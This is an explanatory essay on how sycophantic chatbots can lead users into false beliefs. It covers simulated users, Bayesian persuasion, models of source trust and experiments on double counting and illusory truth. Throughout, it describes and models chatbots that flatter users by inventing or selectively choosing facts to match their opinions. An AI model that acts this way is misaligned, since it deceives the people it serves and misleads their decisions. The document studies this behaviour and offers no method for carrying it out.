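A chatbot limited to true facts has less room to flatter. If the founder says the shop will last, it can encourage her unless both facts are discouraging, which happens 36% of the time. If she says it will fail, it can discourage her unless both facts are encouraging, which happens 16% of the time. At even odds she states each opinion half the time, so 40% of the replies are encouraging, the same as with an honest chatbot. At first, therefore, choosing which fact to share does not push her towards the falsehood.

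If a few misleading facts tip her the wrong way, her error can start to sustain itself. At π = 1, this happens once she is more than about 71% confident that the shop will last, because more than half of the replies then encourage her. Three more encouraging replies than discouraging ones are enough to get her there from even odds. If conversations could go on indefinitely, about 15% of naive users would end up 99% confident in the falsehood, compared with half of those whose chatbot may invent facts.

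The two chatbots also differ in how much sycophancy it takes to keep someone in a false belief. Suppose a naive user is already almost certain that the doomed shop will last. If the chatbot can invent facts, most of its replies will encourage her once π exceeds about 0.17. If it can only report true facts, π has to exceed about 0.42. Below those levels, discouraging replies still outnumber encouraging ones and tend to correct her belief, though more slowly than an honest chatbot's would. Banning invention therefore helps protect people who already hold a false belief, even though it doesn't remove the bias.

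### The user who suspects flattery

Chandra and colleagues built the informed user in layers. The first layer is an impartial chatbot, which the naive user assumes she is talking to. The sycophantic chatbot chooses replies that would please that naive user. The informed user knows it chooses replies this way and interprets them accordingly, but she doesn't know π. She starts by treating every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely, and after each reply she updates her beliefs about π and the shop together.

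Suppose she says ten times that the shop will last, and a chatbot that may invent facts agrees each time. The naive user would be 98.3% confident. For the informed user, the probability of each agreement is π + 0.6(1 − π) if she is right and π + 0.4(1 − π) if she is wrong. Averaging over every value of π, she ends up just under 60% confident. A thousand agreements would not raise her confidence above 60%, the level that a single reply from a chatbot known to be honest would justify. As the run of agreement grows, she puts more weight on high values of π, where agreement is very weak evidence.

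The simulated user learns much more by voicing both opinions, which she does while she is unsure because she draws each statement from her current belief. The chatbot agrees somewhat more often with the true opinion, because its honest replies favor it more often. At π = 0 it agrees with 60% of true statements and 40% of false ones. These figures rise to 80% and 70% at π = 0.5, and to 96% and 94% at π = 0.9. If the chatbot agrees with nearly everything, including opinions that contradict each other, she soon concludes that it is flattering her.

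This explains why her risk falls when sycophancy is frequent. At a high π, she detects the sycophancy, discounts the replies and stays near 50%, so she rarely becomes certain. At a low π, the replies are informative and usually lead her to the truth. In between, the chatbot disagrees often enough to seem informative, and if a few facts it reports honestly happen to mislead her, its flattery can move her further from the truth. Chandra and colleagues found an excess of spirals even at π = 0.5, the average of her starting beliefs about π. Expecting the right amount of flattery on average didn't fully protect her, because she still had to work out which agreeable replies were honest.

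In tests with the informed user, a chatbot that invented facts at random, regardless of what she had said, generally caused fewer spirals than the sycophantic one. This suggests that flattery does harm beyond that of the falsehoods themselves. The exception was when the chatbots invented facts very often, at π = 0.8 and above. The user can detect frequent flattery because the replies keep matching her opinions, but random inventions don't follow a pattern she could notice.

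Flattery is harder to detect when the chatbot selects true facts than when it invents them. If the user voices each opinion equally often, an honest chatbot agrees with her 50% of the time, and one that always flatters by inventing facts agrees 100%. One that always flatters but uses only true facts agrees 74% of the time, because sometimes neither fact supports her opinion. An inventing chatbot would agree just as often if it flattered on only 48% of turns, so constant flattery with true facts looks like moderate flattery. Chandra and colleagues suggest that this is why the factual chatbot caused more spirals than the inventing one for the informed user.

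Another reason may be that the factual chatbot remains worth listening to. Because the facts limit its choices, it agrees with true statements 20 percentage points more often than with false ones, however often it flatters. The informed user can keep learning from it at values of π where she would ignore the inventing chatbot. She will then reach 99% confidence more often, usually in the truth but occasionally in the falsehood. We can't tell from a count of false certainties whether a source has become more deceptive or just persuades its listener more often of both truths and falsehoods.

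The same problem affects Konigsberg's main result. He had each user talk afterwards to a friend who took her at her word, and measured how much less the friend believed the truth than if the user's chatbot had been honest. The informed user passed on roughly 85% to 95% as much of this "contagion" as the naive user, even though she was almost never deluded herself. Konigsberg argues that her moderate views carry a hidden bias, which the friend fails to discount, but the measure counts ignorance as well as bias. At π = 1, an informed user who has learned nothing stays near 50% and gives her friend evidence that leans neither way. Half of naive users are sure of the truth and half of the falsehood, so their evidence also leans neither way on average. Both groups learn less than they would have from an honest chatbot.

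His results for the factual chatbot fit this reading. When informed users talked to it, the shortfall was too small to distinguish from zero, as we would expect if they had kept learning from its facts.

### Are these ideal Bayesians?

Chandra and colleagues claim in their paper's title that the spirals occur "even in ideal Bayesians", and others have repeated the claim in stronger terms. A United Nations University blog post, *the echo chamber in your pocket*, has the heading "Even a perfectly rational person can be driven to delusion". Whether the claim is right depends on which user it describes.

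The naive user is only boundedly rational, and she cannot change her mind about the chatbot, however many suspiciously agreeable replies she gets. Her spirals, which produce the figure of one half, therefore do not show that rational updating leads to delusion.

The informed user is a better test, because her model of the chatbot is correct and she is uncertain only about π. A theorem limits how often she can go wrong. In the simplest case, the chatbot is honest and the shop will fail. An encouraging reply has a probability of 0.4 and multiplies her odds that the shop will last by 1.5. A discouraging reply has a probability of 0.6 and multiplies them by 2/3. The average multiplier is 0.4 × 1.5 + 0.6 × 2/3 = 1, so her odds on the falsehood, like a gambler's money in a series of fair bets, may rise or fall but don't grow on average.

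This holds for any correct model, however complicated the replies. When the shop is going to fail, each reply multiplies the odds that it will last by

p(reply | last) / p(reply | fail)

and that reply occurs with probability p(reply | fail). To get the average multiplier, we multiply the two and add up over all possible replies. The terms p(reply | fail) cancel, leaving the sum of p(reply | last), which is 1. *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (2020) gives the same proof for posterior odds in general.

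Suppose many gamblers start with $1 each and stop if they ever reach $99. Fair bets keep their average at $1, so at most one in 99 can reach $99. Otherwise, those gamblers alone would hold more than $1 for every gambler who started. This limit is an example of Ville's inequality, which *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) traces to work by Jean Ville in 1939. As *Real-time Program Evaluation using Anytime-valid Rank Tests* (2025) puts it, the chance of ever doubling your money in a sequence of fair bets is at most 50%.

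A confidence of 99% means odds of 99 to 1, so an informed user who starts at even odds has at most a 1/99 chance, or about 1%, of ever becoming 99% confident in the falsehood. This limit applies however long she talks, even if she quits when she is most confident, which matters because people tend to stop asking once they feel convinced. If she started with 70% confidence in the falsehood, her starting odds would be 2.33 to 1 and the limit would rise in proportion, to 2.4%.

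The actual rate is usually a little lower than the limit. With the honest chatbot it was 0.8%, because her odds move in jumps and the first value above 99 is about 130. The limit is exact only when the odds don't overshoot the threshold, as *Improving Wald's (approximate) sequential probability ratio test by avoiding overshoot* (2024) explains.

However, the informed user calculates the probability of each reply by averaging over her beliefs about π, so the bets are fair only on average over those beliefs. At a particular π, they may favour the falsehood. The same problem arises in experiments that researchers stop once the results look convincing. *Optional Stopping with Bayes Factors* (2018) explains that Bayesian odds remain calibrated under any stopping rule, but in general only as an average over the prior. In *Why optional stopping can be a problem for Bayesians* (2017), simulations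 that fixed the unknown quantity at a particular value produced somewhat miscalibrated odds, and optional stopping made the error much larger. *Bayesian Inference Procedures for A/B Testing* (2026) makes a similar point about tests comparing two versions of a product. A limit on how often these tests miss a real effect holds on average, but they may miss small effects more often.

The average still limits how often the informed user in the simulation can spiral. She considers all values of π equally likely. The values from 0.1 to 0.5, where Chandra and colleagues found an excess of spirals when the chatbot could invent facts, make up 40% of that range, so her average rate of spirals across them can be at most 1/99 divided by 0.4, or 2.5%. The rate could exceed 2.5% at one value only if it were lower at others. Konigsberg found a rate below 0.2% at every value he tried, but he ran as few as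 800 conversations at some settings, so he could easily have missed small differences.

How much the limit protects her depends on how likely she thought flattery was beforehand. Suppose she had thought there was a 5% chance that the chatbot was a flatterer and a 95% chance that it was honest. If it was a flatterer, the limit would allow a spiral rate of up to 20%. If she had given flattery only a 1% chance, the limit would guarantee her nothing against a flatterer. The naive user gives flattery no chance at all, so the limit applies to her only when the chatbot is honest.

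The simulation shows that even a user with a correct model of the chatbot can sometimes be misled more often than if the chatbot were honest, but not that such a user is likely to become deluded. A person who is calibrated at 99% confidence is wrong one time in a hundred, whatever her source, so some false certainties are unavoidable. But at π = 1, about half of the naive users who reach 99% confidence are wrong.

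Chandra and colleagues reply that even a slight increase matters when so many people use chatbots, and they quote OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's remark that 0.1% of a billion users is a million people. That is a good reason to care about small effects, but we can't use the increase in the model to estimate how many real people are affected. Its size depends on the model's invented facts, each worth odds of 3 to 2, and on users who voice their opinions in proportion to their beliefs.

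The informed user is also much better prepared than a real person would be. She knows exactly how the chatbot chooses its flattering replies and how informative each honest fact is, and she remembers every exchange. A warning that chatbots flatter gives a real user only a small part of that knowledge, and how real users respond to such warnings has to be tested separately.

### Persuading someone who knows the rules

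Economists had already studied how far a sender can influence a listener who understands exactly what the sender is doing. In the main example in *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011), a prosecutor and a judge both think there is a 30% chance that a defendant is guilty. The judge will convict if guilt is at least as likely as innocence, and the prosecutor always wants a conviction. The prosecutor can choose what kind of investigation to run, but the law requires him to report the full result.

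His best choice is an investigation that, out of 100 defendants, incriminates all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. The judge knows how the investigation works, so she correctly concludes that an incriminated defendant has a 50% chance of being guilty. She convicts all 60, although both of them knew that only 30 defendants were guilty. The promoter who could show the founder just one report was using the same method.

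The judge remains calibrated throughout. Her confidence in guilt is 50% in 60 cases and zero in the other 40, which averages to the 30% she started with. Her belief moves with the facts, so when she is 50% confident, the defendant is guilty half the time. Batista and Griffiths' founders also kept their average, even though each founder's belief moved with her own guess. An unchanged average is therefore no evidence that people are updating well.

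The prosecutor succeeds because the judge acts once she is 50% sure, not because he can make her certain of something false. If she required 99%, even his best investigation would incriminate only about 0.4% of innocent defendants. Ville's inequality gives the same limit for someone who starts with odds of 3 to 7. A skilled persuader can reach that limit but can't exceed it as long as the listener has the correct model.

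Konigsberg describes the sycophancy model as an application of Bayesian persuasion to chatbots. The comparison fits the informed user better than the naive one, who doesn't know what rule the chatbot follows. The aims also differ. The prosecutor in Bayesian persuasion always wants the same verdict, while the sycophantic chatbot supports whatever the user has just said, and would help convince her of the opposite if she changed her mind. Its user can therefore expose it by voicing both opinions, whereas the judge would gain nothing by telling the prosecutor that she now believed the defendant was innocent.

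Kamenica and Gentzkow also assume that the sender cannot conceal or distort a result once he has it. A chatbot that reports only one of two true facts conceals the other. If the user knows the selection rule, she can treat the choice of fact as part of the evidence, which puts her back in the judge's position. Otherwise, she commits selection neglect.

### A model with a tipping point

Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026), in *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap*, treat the same feedback as a problem in physics. Their user's belief is a single number, L, the logarithm of her odds, so that L is zero at 50% confidence, positive when she leans towards the delusion and negative when she leans towards reality. In the simplest version, where neither view has a head start, L changes at the rate

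aL − 2r sinh L

The first term is the feedback, which pushes her further in the direction she already leans. Its strength, a, is the product of how strongly the chatbot echoes her and how much she enjoys flattery. The second term is her tendency to return to the middle. It depends on r, the rate at which she would switch between the two views without the chatbot, and grows steeply as she becomes more extreme.

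When a is less than 2r, she always drifts back to 50%. When a is greater than 2r, 50% becomes unstable, and any small lean grows until she settles on one side or the other. With feedback at twice the threshold, she settles at about 90% confidence in one of the two views. Strong enough outside evidence can push her back across 50%, and the strength required grows with a.

The threshold exists because the model assumes a pull towards the middle, which a Bayesian would not have. Someone who had reached 90% by Bayes' rule would stay there until she met new evidence. A fully sycophantic chatbot therefore brings most naive users to near certainty in Chandra and colleagues' simulation, while in Ghosh and colleagues' model feedback has to be almost eleven times the threshold to hold anyone at 99%. Ghosh and colleagues also assume that flattery has almost no effect on an informed user, whereas Chandra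 and colleagues set out to measure that protection. Ghosh and colleagues' model shows how a small increase in flattery could suddenly change a belief, but they did not estimate a or r from any real user. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026), by contrast, fitted a model of mutual influence to real chat logs.

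## Judging a source's reliability by whether it agrees with you

The informed user in the simulations learned about her shop and how often the chatbot flattered her at the same time. Real users also judge a chatbot by its replies, and a natural test is whether it agrees with what they already believe. Agreement then both supports the claim and raises their trust in the source, which makes the same agreement seem like stronger evidence.

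### Trust after one agreement

Suppose a founder is 70% confident that her shop will last. She asks a source whether it will, and the source says yes. She knows nothing about the source and thinks it is equally likely to be 90% accurate or worthless. Her conclusion should depend on whether a worthless source would guess at random or say yes to everyone. The table shows how many of 1,000 founders in her position would hear a yes if 500 consulted a 90% accurate source and 500 a worthless one.

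| | Shops that will last | Shops that will fail | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes from an accurate source | 315 | 15 | 330 |
| Yes from a worthless source, if it guesses | 175 | 75 | 250 |
| Yes from a worthless source, if it always says yes | 350 | 150 | 500 |

If worthless sources guess, 580 founders hear a yes. Of these, 490 have shops that will last, so her confidence should rise to 84.5%. Of the same 580, 330 consulted an accurate source, so her trust in her source should rise from 50% to 57%.

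If worthless sources always say yes, 830 founders hear a yes. A founder who hears one should raise her confidence only to 80% and lower her trust in the source to 40%. An accurate source says yes to 66% of founders like her, so a yes should increase her trust only if a worthless source would say yes less than 66% of the time.

If a chatbot approves everything but a founder expects a bad chatbot to make random mistakes, her trust in it will rise when it should fall. After ten yeses, she would be 99.6% sure that the chatbot was accurate and 99.9% sure that her shop would last. If she had allowed for a source that always says yes, she would be only 20% sure of the chatbot and 76% sure of the shop, because an accurate source that judged the plan afresh each time would probably have said no at least once.

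### Counting one yes twice

The 84.5% already accounts for what the yes shows about the source's reliability. But she might reason in two steps. She first raises her trust in the source to 57% because it agreed with her. Then she returns to her original 70% confidence in the claim and updates on the same yes, using the higher trust. This gives 86%, because she has counted one reply twice, first as evidence that the source is reliable and then, at that higher reliability, as evidence for the claim.

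Hsiaw and Cheng (2016), in *Distrust in Experts and the Origins of Disagreement*, call this mistake *pre-screening*. In their theory, people first use an expert's statements to judge how credible the expert is, then use the same statements, weighted by that credibility, to form their beliefs. The paper shows that first impressions of an expert can then create lasting disagreement, even among people who start with the same beliefs and see the same information.

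The two-step method also makes the order of replies matter. A yes and a no from the same source should cancel out and leave the founder at 70%. If she uses each reply twice, she ends at 78% when the yes comes first and 71% when the no comes first. The early yes raises her confidence, so the later no looks like a mistake by the source.

The error compounds over several rounds, and a second, subtler error appears. The table assumes that worthless sources guess and that accurate ones make a fresh judgment each time.

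| Yeses so far | All replies weighed together | Trust and belief updated separately after each reply | Raised trust also reused on the same reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.5% | 84.5% | 86% |
| 2 | 90% | 94% | 95% |
| 3 | 94% | 98% | 99% |
| 5 | 98% | 99.9% | 99.97% |

The founder in the third column never uses a reply twice within a round, and after one yes her confidence is exactly right. Her mistake is to carry only two numbers into the second round, 84.5% confidence in the shop and 57% confidence that the source is accurate. She forgets that her confidence in the shop should be 95% if the source is accurate, but still only 70% if it is a guesser. She uses 84.5% in both cases, and so judges the source partly by a belief that came from the source.

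Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn (2020) explain in *Formal models of source reliability* that the correct method considers all the reports together, starting from the original trust and the original belief. They doubt that real people could do this, since it would mean remembering every report and recalculating from the beginning each time. They also point out that under the correct method, any trust the source gains along the way has no further effect on a person's belief in the claim. Someone who comes to trust a source because it keeps agreeing with her is therefore never justified in treating that added trust as a further reason to believe the claim.

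Her increased trust in the source can properly affect her view of a different question. If she is 50% confident about something unrelated to the shop, a yes from the same source should now raise her confidence to 73%, instead of 70% as before.

### Models of trust and belief together

Merdes and colleagues compare two influential models of this problem. In the first, which Bovens and Hartmann published in 2003, a reliable source is always right, and an unreliable one says yes with a fixed probability *a* whatever the truth. If *h* is a person's belief in the claim and *r* is her trust in the source, then after a yes

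new belief = h[r + (1 − r)a] / [hr + (1 − r)a]

new trust = hr / [hr + (1 − r)a]

Agreement raises trust in the source only if *h* is greater than *a*. Bovens and Hartmann usually set *a* to 0.5, which suits a broken instrument better than a flattering chatbot. If *a* were 0.95, agreement would lower the trust of anyone less than 95% sure of the claim.

In their model, a reliable source never errs, so a source that contradicts itself even once must be unreliable. If a source answers the same question yes, no and yes, trust in it drops to zero and belief returns to where it started.

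Olsson's model, from 2011, allows every degree of reliability, from a source that is always right to one that is always wrong. People who use it normally update their trust in the source and their belief in the claim separately after each report, so a report against a belief can end up strengthening it. Suppose a founder is 90% confident that her shop will succeed and expects an adviser to be right about two times in three, though she is quite unsure of that figure. The adviser tells her three times that the shop will fail. The first two reports lower her confidence to 82% and then 79%, but they also lower her estimate of how often the adviser is right to 47%. Because she now expects the adviser to be wrong more often than right, the third report raises her confidence to 81%. If she had weighed all three reports together, she would have ended at 69%.

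Von Sydow, Merdes and Hahn (2019), in *The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust*, simulated the effect of this in groups of 50 people who used Olsson's model and talked to their neighbours. When the evidence from the world was right 66% of the time, people who revised their trust approached the truth faster at first than people whose trust was fixed, but the fixed-trust group later overtook them. Some of the groups that revised their trust split into camps with opposite beliefs, even though nobody in the simulation was motivated to believe anything. The split was stable because each camp could read the other's objections as support.

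Two people can also come to disagree without changing how much they trust each source. Suppose both start out 50% confident in a claim, then hear one source support it and another contradict it. If each person thinks a different source is 80% accurate and the other 60%, one will end up 73% confident in the claim and the other 27%.

Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow (2018), in *How good is your evidence and how would you know?*, tested whether revising trust by agreement makes people more accurate. They simulated a person who received ten reports from one source and updated using Olsson's model, and compared her with someone who never changed an initial trust of about two thirds. When both started undecided about the claim, their average errors were almost the same, and the person who revised her trust did slightly worse with a highly reliable source. Neither could recognise a source that was usually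 wrong. Merdes and colleagues repeated the test with a version of the Bovens and Hartmann model and got nearly identical results.

This happens because someone who starts undecided can compare the reports only with one another. She would expect nine yeses and one no from a 90% accurate source if the claim is true, and equally from a source that is wrong 90% of the time if the claim is false. Which explanation she favors depends on how much she trusted the source at the start. Knowing in advance how often such claims are true improved the simulated person's estimates of trust, but it improved her beliefs much less. When that prior knowledge was very strong, she nearly ignored the source.

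### When agreement is a good guide

Whether a source agrees with you should probably count for something when you judge its reliability. If a person is right more often than not, an accurate source will agree with her more often than a random one will. Merdes and colleagues open with the example of Anna, who believes that vaccines do not cause autism and sees a remote acquaintance endorse the claim that they do. It seems reasonable for her to trust the acquaintance less. Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018) found in *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* that people revise their view of a source according to how expected its claims are.

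*Ideological Bias and Trust in Information Sources* (Gentzkow, Wong and Zhang, 2024) makes the strongest case for judging sources by whether they agree with you, and also shows how easily this method fails. In its model, a person hears reports on a long series of separate questions, never learns the true answers, and compares each report with her own rough judgment. If her judgment is unbiased and she knows how accurate it is, she eventually learns exactly how accurate each source is, even if her judgment on any one question is weak. She can then learn far more from a good source than she could work out alone. But if she had no judgment of her own that she trusted, she could never tell an accurate source from a worthless one.

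Now suppose her judgment has a slight lean. Gentzkow and colleagues have political leanings in mind, but a lean towards optimism about sales works the same way. Let *a* now be the correlation between her judgment and the truth, and *b* its correlation with the optimistic answer. Let α and β be the same two correlations for the source. Her judgment and the source's reports will then have a correlation of aα + bβ. Because she assumes that her own *b* is zero, she puts the whole correlation down to accuracy and divides it by *a*:

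trust = α + bβ/a

If her judgment is weak (*a* = 0.2) and leans slightly (*b* = 0.1), she will correctly rate an unbiased source with an accuracy of 0.6 at 0.6. But she will rate a strongly optimistic source, with an accuracy of 0.3 and a bias of 0.7, at 0.65, and so prefer the less accurate source. If *a* were 0.8, she would rate the optimistic source at only 0.39. Dividing by *a* amplifies the error. Someone who knows her own judgment is poor expects even an excellent source to match it only loosely, so a slightly closer match looks impressive.

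If she is also unsure how good her judgment is, she may become overconfident in it, since being accurate would help explain why she agrees with the source so closely. In the model, hearing sources with other leanings can reduce the distortion, leave it unchanged or make it worse.

The method also requires the source to form its answers without seeing hers. A chatbot that has read the founder's forecast before giving its own violates this condition. If it simply repeated her forecasts, the match would be perfect, and under the model, she would have to conclude that both she and the chatbot were always right.

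Judging a source by whether it agrees with you works best for people who already know a lot, even when the source has not seen their opinion. In *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff*, Horner and Onuchic (2026) imagine a judge with a rough private clue about the answer who hears from an expert who knows the truth and a quack who knows nothing. The more precise the clue, the more likely the judge is to pick the expert. A founder who asks a chatbot about battery regulations because she knows nothing about them is in the worst position to judge the chatbot by whether it sounds right.

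### Checking a source against known answers

Hahn and colleagues contrast this with *outcome-based* estimation, in which a person compares a source's past reports with what turned out to be true. The arithmetic is the same, but it doesn't use her own opinion. In the opening example, the yes multiplied the odds that the source was accurate rather than guessing by 0.66/0.5, or 1.32. If she had been undecided about the shop, the factor would have been 1, and agreement would not have changed her trust in the source. When the correct answer is known, a right answer from the source multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.5, or 1.8, and a wrong one divides them by 5. Five right answers in a row would raise her trust from 50% to 95%.

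To catch a flatterer, someone needs to ask questions where the pleasing answer is wrong. A source that always says yes will fail the first question whose right answer is no, but it will get a perfect score on ten questions whose right answer is yes, which a 90% accurate source usually won't.

The questions also have to resemble the one she cares about. Both formal models assign a source a single level of reliability, but a chatbot excellent on tax law may still flatter people about their plans. The founder could describe ten little-known shops that opened six years ago, five of which have since closed, and present each as her own idea with the excitement she feels about the real one. She could then estimate the likelihood ratio of the chatbot's approval by dividing its approval rate for the surviving shops by its approval rate for the closed ones. Ten shops give only a rough estimate. If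 the chatbot approved all five failures, that would be strong evidence that it approves bad plans at a high rate, but a chatbot that approves only 55% of bad plans would still approve all five about one time in twenty.

Von Sydow and colleagues raise the philosophical worry that someone has to trust the outcomes too. Even in checking a pregnancy test, they note, nobody observes the pregnancy directly, only a belly or later a baby. In practice, the outcome records don't have to be certain. If the founder's records of which shops closed were right 95% of the time, a match would still multiply the odds by 1.72, compared with 1.8 if they were perfect. The records avoid the circularity because their errors don't depend on her hopes or the chatbot's replies.

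She can't use her own shop as the test, because she would wait five years for a single result. Merdes and colleagues observe that people who use medical tests have the same problem and rely on the extensive trials done before approval. Pooling experience can also help in less formal settings. *The emergent basis of expert trust* describes a simulation in which people came to trust whoever had served them well. When they shared information about reputations, the group identified its most successful members more accurately.

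## How people handle repeated and overlapping reports

Economists have so far assumed in their models that a person treats every report as new. In *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, Enke and Zimmermann (2019) tested whether real people do this by giving participants overlapping reports in a task simple enough that anyone could work out the right answer with pencil and paper.

### A task with a known right answer

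The participants, mostly students in Bonn, estimated how many items an imaginary container held and earned more the closer they came. Four equally reliable computers, A to D, each produced an independent estimate. In one task the estimates were 12, 9, 10 and 0, so the best answer was their average, 7.75.

One group saw those four numbers. The other group saw A's estimate of 12 and three intermediaries' reports of 10.5, 11 and 6, each the average of A's estimate and one other computer's. Both groups had the same information, because anyone who knows that 10.5 is the average of 12 and B's estimate can work out that B's estimate was 9. But a person who averages the four numbers on the screen gets 9.88. This gives A's estimate five eighths of the weight instead of a quarter, because it is also part of every other report.

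Enke and Zimmermann measure this error with a naivety score, χ:

χ = (estimate − right answer) / (full double-counting answer − right answer)

A χ of 0 means the estimate is correct, and a χ of 1 means full correlation neglect. The median estimate in this task was 9.2, which gives a χ of 0.68. Each person did ten such tasks with different numbers, and Enke and Zimmermann used the median of each person's ten χ values as that person's score. The median score was also 0.68 among the 47 people who saw overlapping reports, and 0.05 among the 47 who saw independent reports.

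The estimates erred toward A's number whether it was high or low, so the error isn't a form of optimism. The same habit would have made the founder too pessimistic if a chatbot had repeated one discouraging opinion to her all evening.

Double counting also did not always produce a worse answer. The container in the example held 10 items, so the double-counted answer of 9.88 was closer than the correct average of 7.75, and full double counting was closer in four of the ten tasks. On average, though, it does worse. If each computer's estimate has a variance of σ², the correct average has a variance of 0.25σ² and the double-counted one has 0.44σ², so its typical error is about a third larger. Double counting four estimates is about as accurate as correctly averaging 2.3 estimates.

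People who saw overlapping reports earned less, an average of €10.25 compared with €12.92. Higher stakes did not help them much, as the median χ was 0.65 when Enke and Zimmermann tripled the stakes. Scores also did not improve over the ten rounds, but participants got no feedback between rounds to learn from.

A market version did provide feedback. Its 288 participants traded assets whose value was the number they had to estimate, and they learned that number after every round. They wrote down their own estimates before trading, and the median χ among those who saw overlapping reports was 0.69. Prices were wrong in the direction that double counting predicts. The feedback may have taught traders little because, as the ten tasks show, a person who double counts is often closer to the truth by luck.

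The size of the error varied widely around the median of 0.68. When Enke and Zimmermann fitted a model with two types of participant, about 17% had an average χ of 0.06 and the other 83% averaged 0.79. In the 2013 version of the paper, they also report that people with lower cognitive ability were more prone to the error.

### Why people count twice

The participants understood the rules. Enke and Zimmermann explain that nobody could begin the task without correctly answering questions such as what an intermediary would report if A said 6 and B said 12. The experimenters varied the task to find out why participants still made mistakes.

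| Version | What changed | Median χ |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Nothing | 0.68 |
| Low complexity | Fewer computers produced the estimates | 0.00 |
| Many stimuli | A different number of computers, and a different rule for the intermediaries' reports | 0.25 |
| Alternating | Participants switched between overlapping and independent reports, and knew which they were getting | 0.02 |
| Intermediaries | A hint asked participants to think about what the intermediaries do | 0.09 |
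| Math | The instructions said to work out the average of the four computers' estimates | 0.00 |

The math version shows that arithmetic was not the main obstacle, since most participants could recover the hidden estimates and average them once they knew what to calculate. The intermediaries version gave participants much less help. A short paragraph, shown on screen throughout every task, asked them to think carefully about what the intermediaries did and what this implied for their reports. It didn't mention double counting or explain how to correct for it, but the median still fell nearly to zero.

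Participants in the alternating version got no hint. They saw both arrangements and had to keep track of which one applied, and the contrast seems to have been enough to make them notice the overlap. Enke (2016), in *On the Formation and Economic Implications of Subjective Beliefs and Individual Preferences*, concludes that many people struggle to identify the double-counting problem in the first place. The low-complexity result fits this explanation, since overlap is easier to spot among fewer reports. The many-stimuli version is harder to interpret because it changed two things at once, and its median of 0.25 means that part of the error remained.

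Enke and Zimmermann also tested whether people take whatever numbers they see at face value. They had the intermediaries multiply independent estimates by 1.5. Participants undid the multiplication, and their median χ was 0.00.

A further version combined both problems. The intermediaries averaged in A's estimate as before, and then a machine added a known number to each of their reports. In the example that number was −6, so participants saw 12, 4.5, 5 and 0. The simple average of these is 5.38. Correcting for the −6 gives 9.88, and removing the overlap as well gives 7.75. The median answer was 9. Most people corrected for the number the machine had added but still double counted A's estimate.

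This may be why it is easier to grasp that chatbots flatter than that ten replies provide about as much evidence as one. Flattery resembles the −6 because a person can imagine subtracting it from each reply. Overlap is a relation between replies, so nobody can see it by examining a single reply. The comparison is loose, since the participants knew the exact size of the distortion and a chatbot's user never does.

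A minority of people kept double counting even after the experimenters told them what to calculate. The average χ, which is more sensitive than the median to people who still made large errors, was 0.62 in the overlapping versions. It fell to about 0.25 with the hint about intermediaries and 0.33 with the instruction to average the computers' estimates.

The size of the error also depends on the setting. In a version where all four reports came through intermediaries and participants knew the range of likely answers, the median χ was 0.39. The error also appeared in a more realistic task. In the 2013 version of their paper, Enke and Zimmermann asked people to predict German economic growth from two newspaper articles about overlapping forecasts, and they again neglected the overlap.

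The founder is in a worse position than the participants. They had a diagram showing which intermediary had heard from which computer, while she has only a chat window. They could also recover the hidden estimates exactly once they noticed the overlap. Even if she notices that all ten replies draw on her own description, she will still have to judge how much to discount them.

On the other hand, her replies plainly come from one source. The participants saw four different numbers from four differently labelled devices, which made it natural to count them as four separate reports. People might do better when they know they are hearing from the same source again.

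### One voice or several

In *Inferring the Popularity of an Opinion From Its Familiarity*, Weaver, Garcia and colleagues (2007) had participants read opinions from members of a group and then estimate how widely the group shared them. Participants thought an opinion was more common when one member repeated it, even when they knew that the same person had said it each time. Weaver and colleagues traced the effect to how easily the opinion came to mind, rather than to conscious reasoning about why someone would repeat it.

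Repetition may therefore still sway the founder somewhat, even if she knows the replies share a source. But the participants were judging how popular an opinion was, and she wants to know whether hers is true. One enthusiast could make her overestimate how many people like electric bicycles without changing her view of whether the shop will last.

Foster and colleagues (2012, *Acta Psychologica*) showed people a video of a crime and then had them read three eyewitness reports containing misleading claims. The claims appeared in one report or in all three, and the reports came from one witness or from three. Repeated claims misled people more, regardless of how many witnesses had made them. A second group, who had not seen the video, read the same reports and were more confident in the repeated claims, again regardless of the number of witnesses.

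These readers made two errors. They gave one witness credit for repeating herself, and they gave three witnesses no extra credit for agreeing.

In *The Illusion of Consensus* (2019), Yousif, Aboody and Keil also found that people did not account for where agreement came from. Participants read several articles that reached the same conclusion and relied on either different primary sources or a single shared one. They were equally confident in both cases, even when they had just said that agreement between independent sources was more believable.

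The participants' equal confidence could mean that they trusted the shared source too much or the separate sources too little. Connor Desai, Xie and Hayes (2022), in *Getting to the source of the illusion of consensus*, suggested that people were unsure whether the separate sources were independent. If two institutes might have used the same data, it is reasonable to treat their agreement cautiously. When the experimenters made the independence clear, people were more confident in the true consensus, which came from separate sources, than in the false one, which came from a shared source.

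That result matches what happened in Bonn. People can use information about where reports came from, but often they need someone to point it out. The result also suggests that the founder will get the full benefit of an independent second opinion, from her accountant or anyone else, only if she knows what it was based on.

### When repetition makes a claim feel true

Repetition can make people believe a statement more even when they don't reason about its source. Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino (1977) had people rate the truth of plausible trivia statements over several sessions, and ratings rose for repeated statements but not for new ones. Psychologists call this the *illusory truth effect*. The usual explanation is that a familiar statement is easier to process, and people mistake that ease for a sign of truth. In *Knowledge Does Not Protect Against Illusory Truth* (2015), Fazio and colleagues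 found the effect even for statements that contradicted what participants knew.

Correlation neglect is an error of inference, which the founder could correct once she realised that the tenth reply repeated the first. With illusory truth, she may infer nothing from the reply, but the sentence "this neighbourhood needs a repair shop" seems more obviously right on the tenth reading than on the first.

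The two explanations make different predictions about a source everyone knows to be worthless. Someone reasoning about evidence would ignore its approval however often it came, while someone relying on familiarity could still be swayed. The explanations also suggest different remedies. A hint that sources overlap addresses only the inference, while reducing familiarity might require reading the claim less often, which would mean ending the conversation.

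Most experiments on repeated voices can't fully separate the effect of familiarity from that of faulty inference. Foster and colleagues thought their participants had taken familiarity as a sign of accuracy, and the finding that the number of witnesses made no difference supports that interpretation. The Bonn experiment is much better evidence of faulty inference, because it repeated no statements and familiarity cannot explain why a person would average 12, 10.5, 11 and 6.

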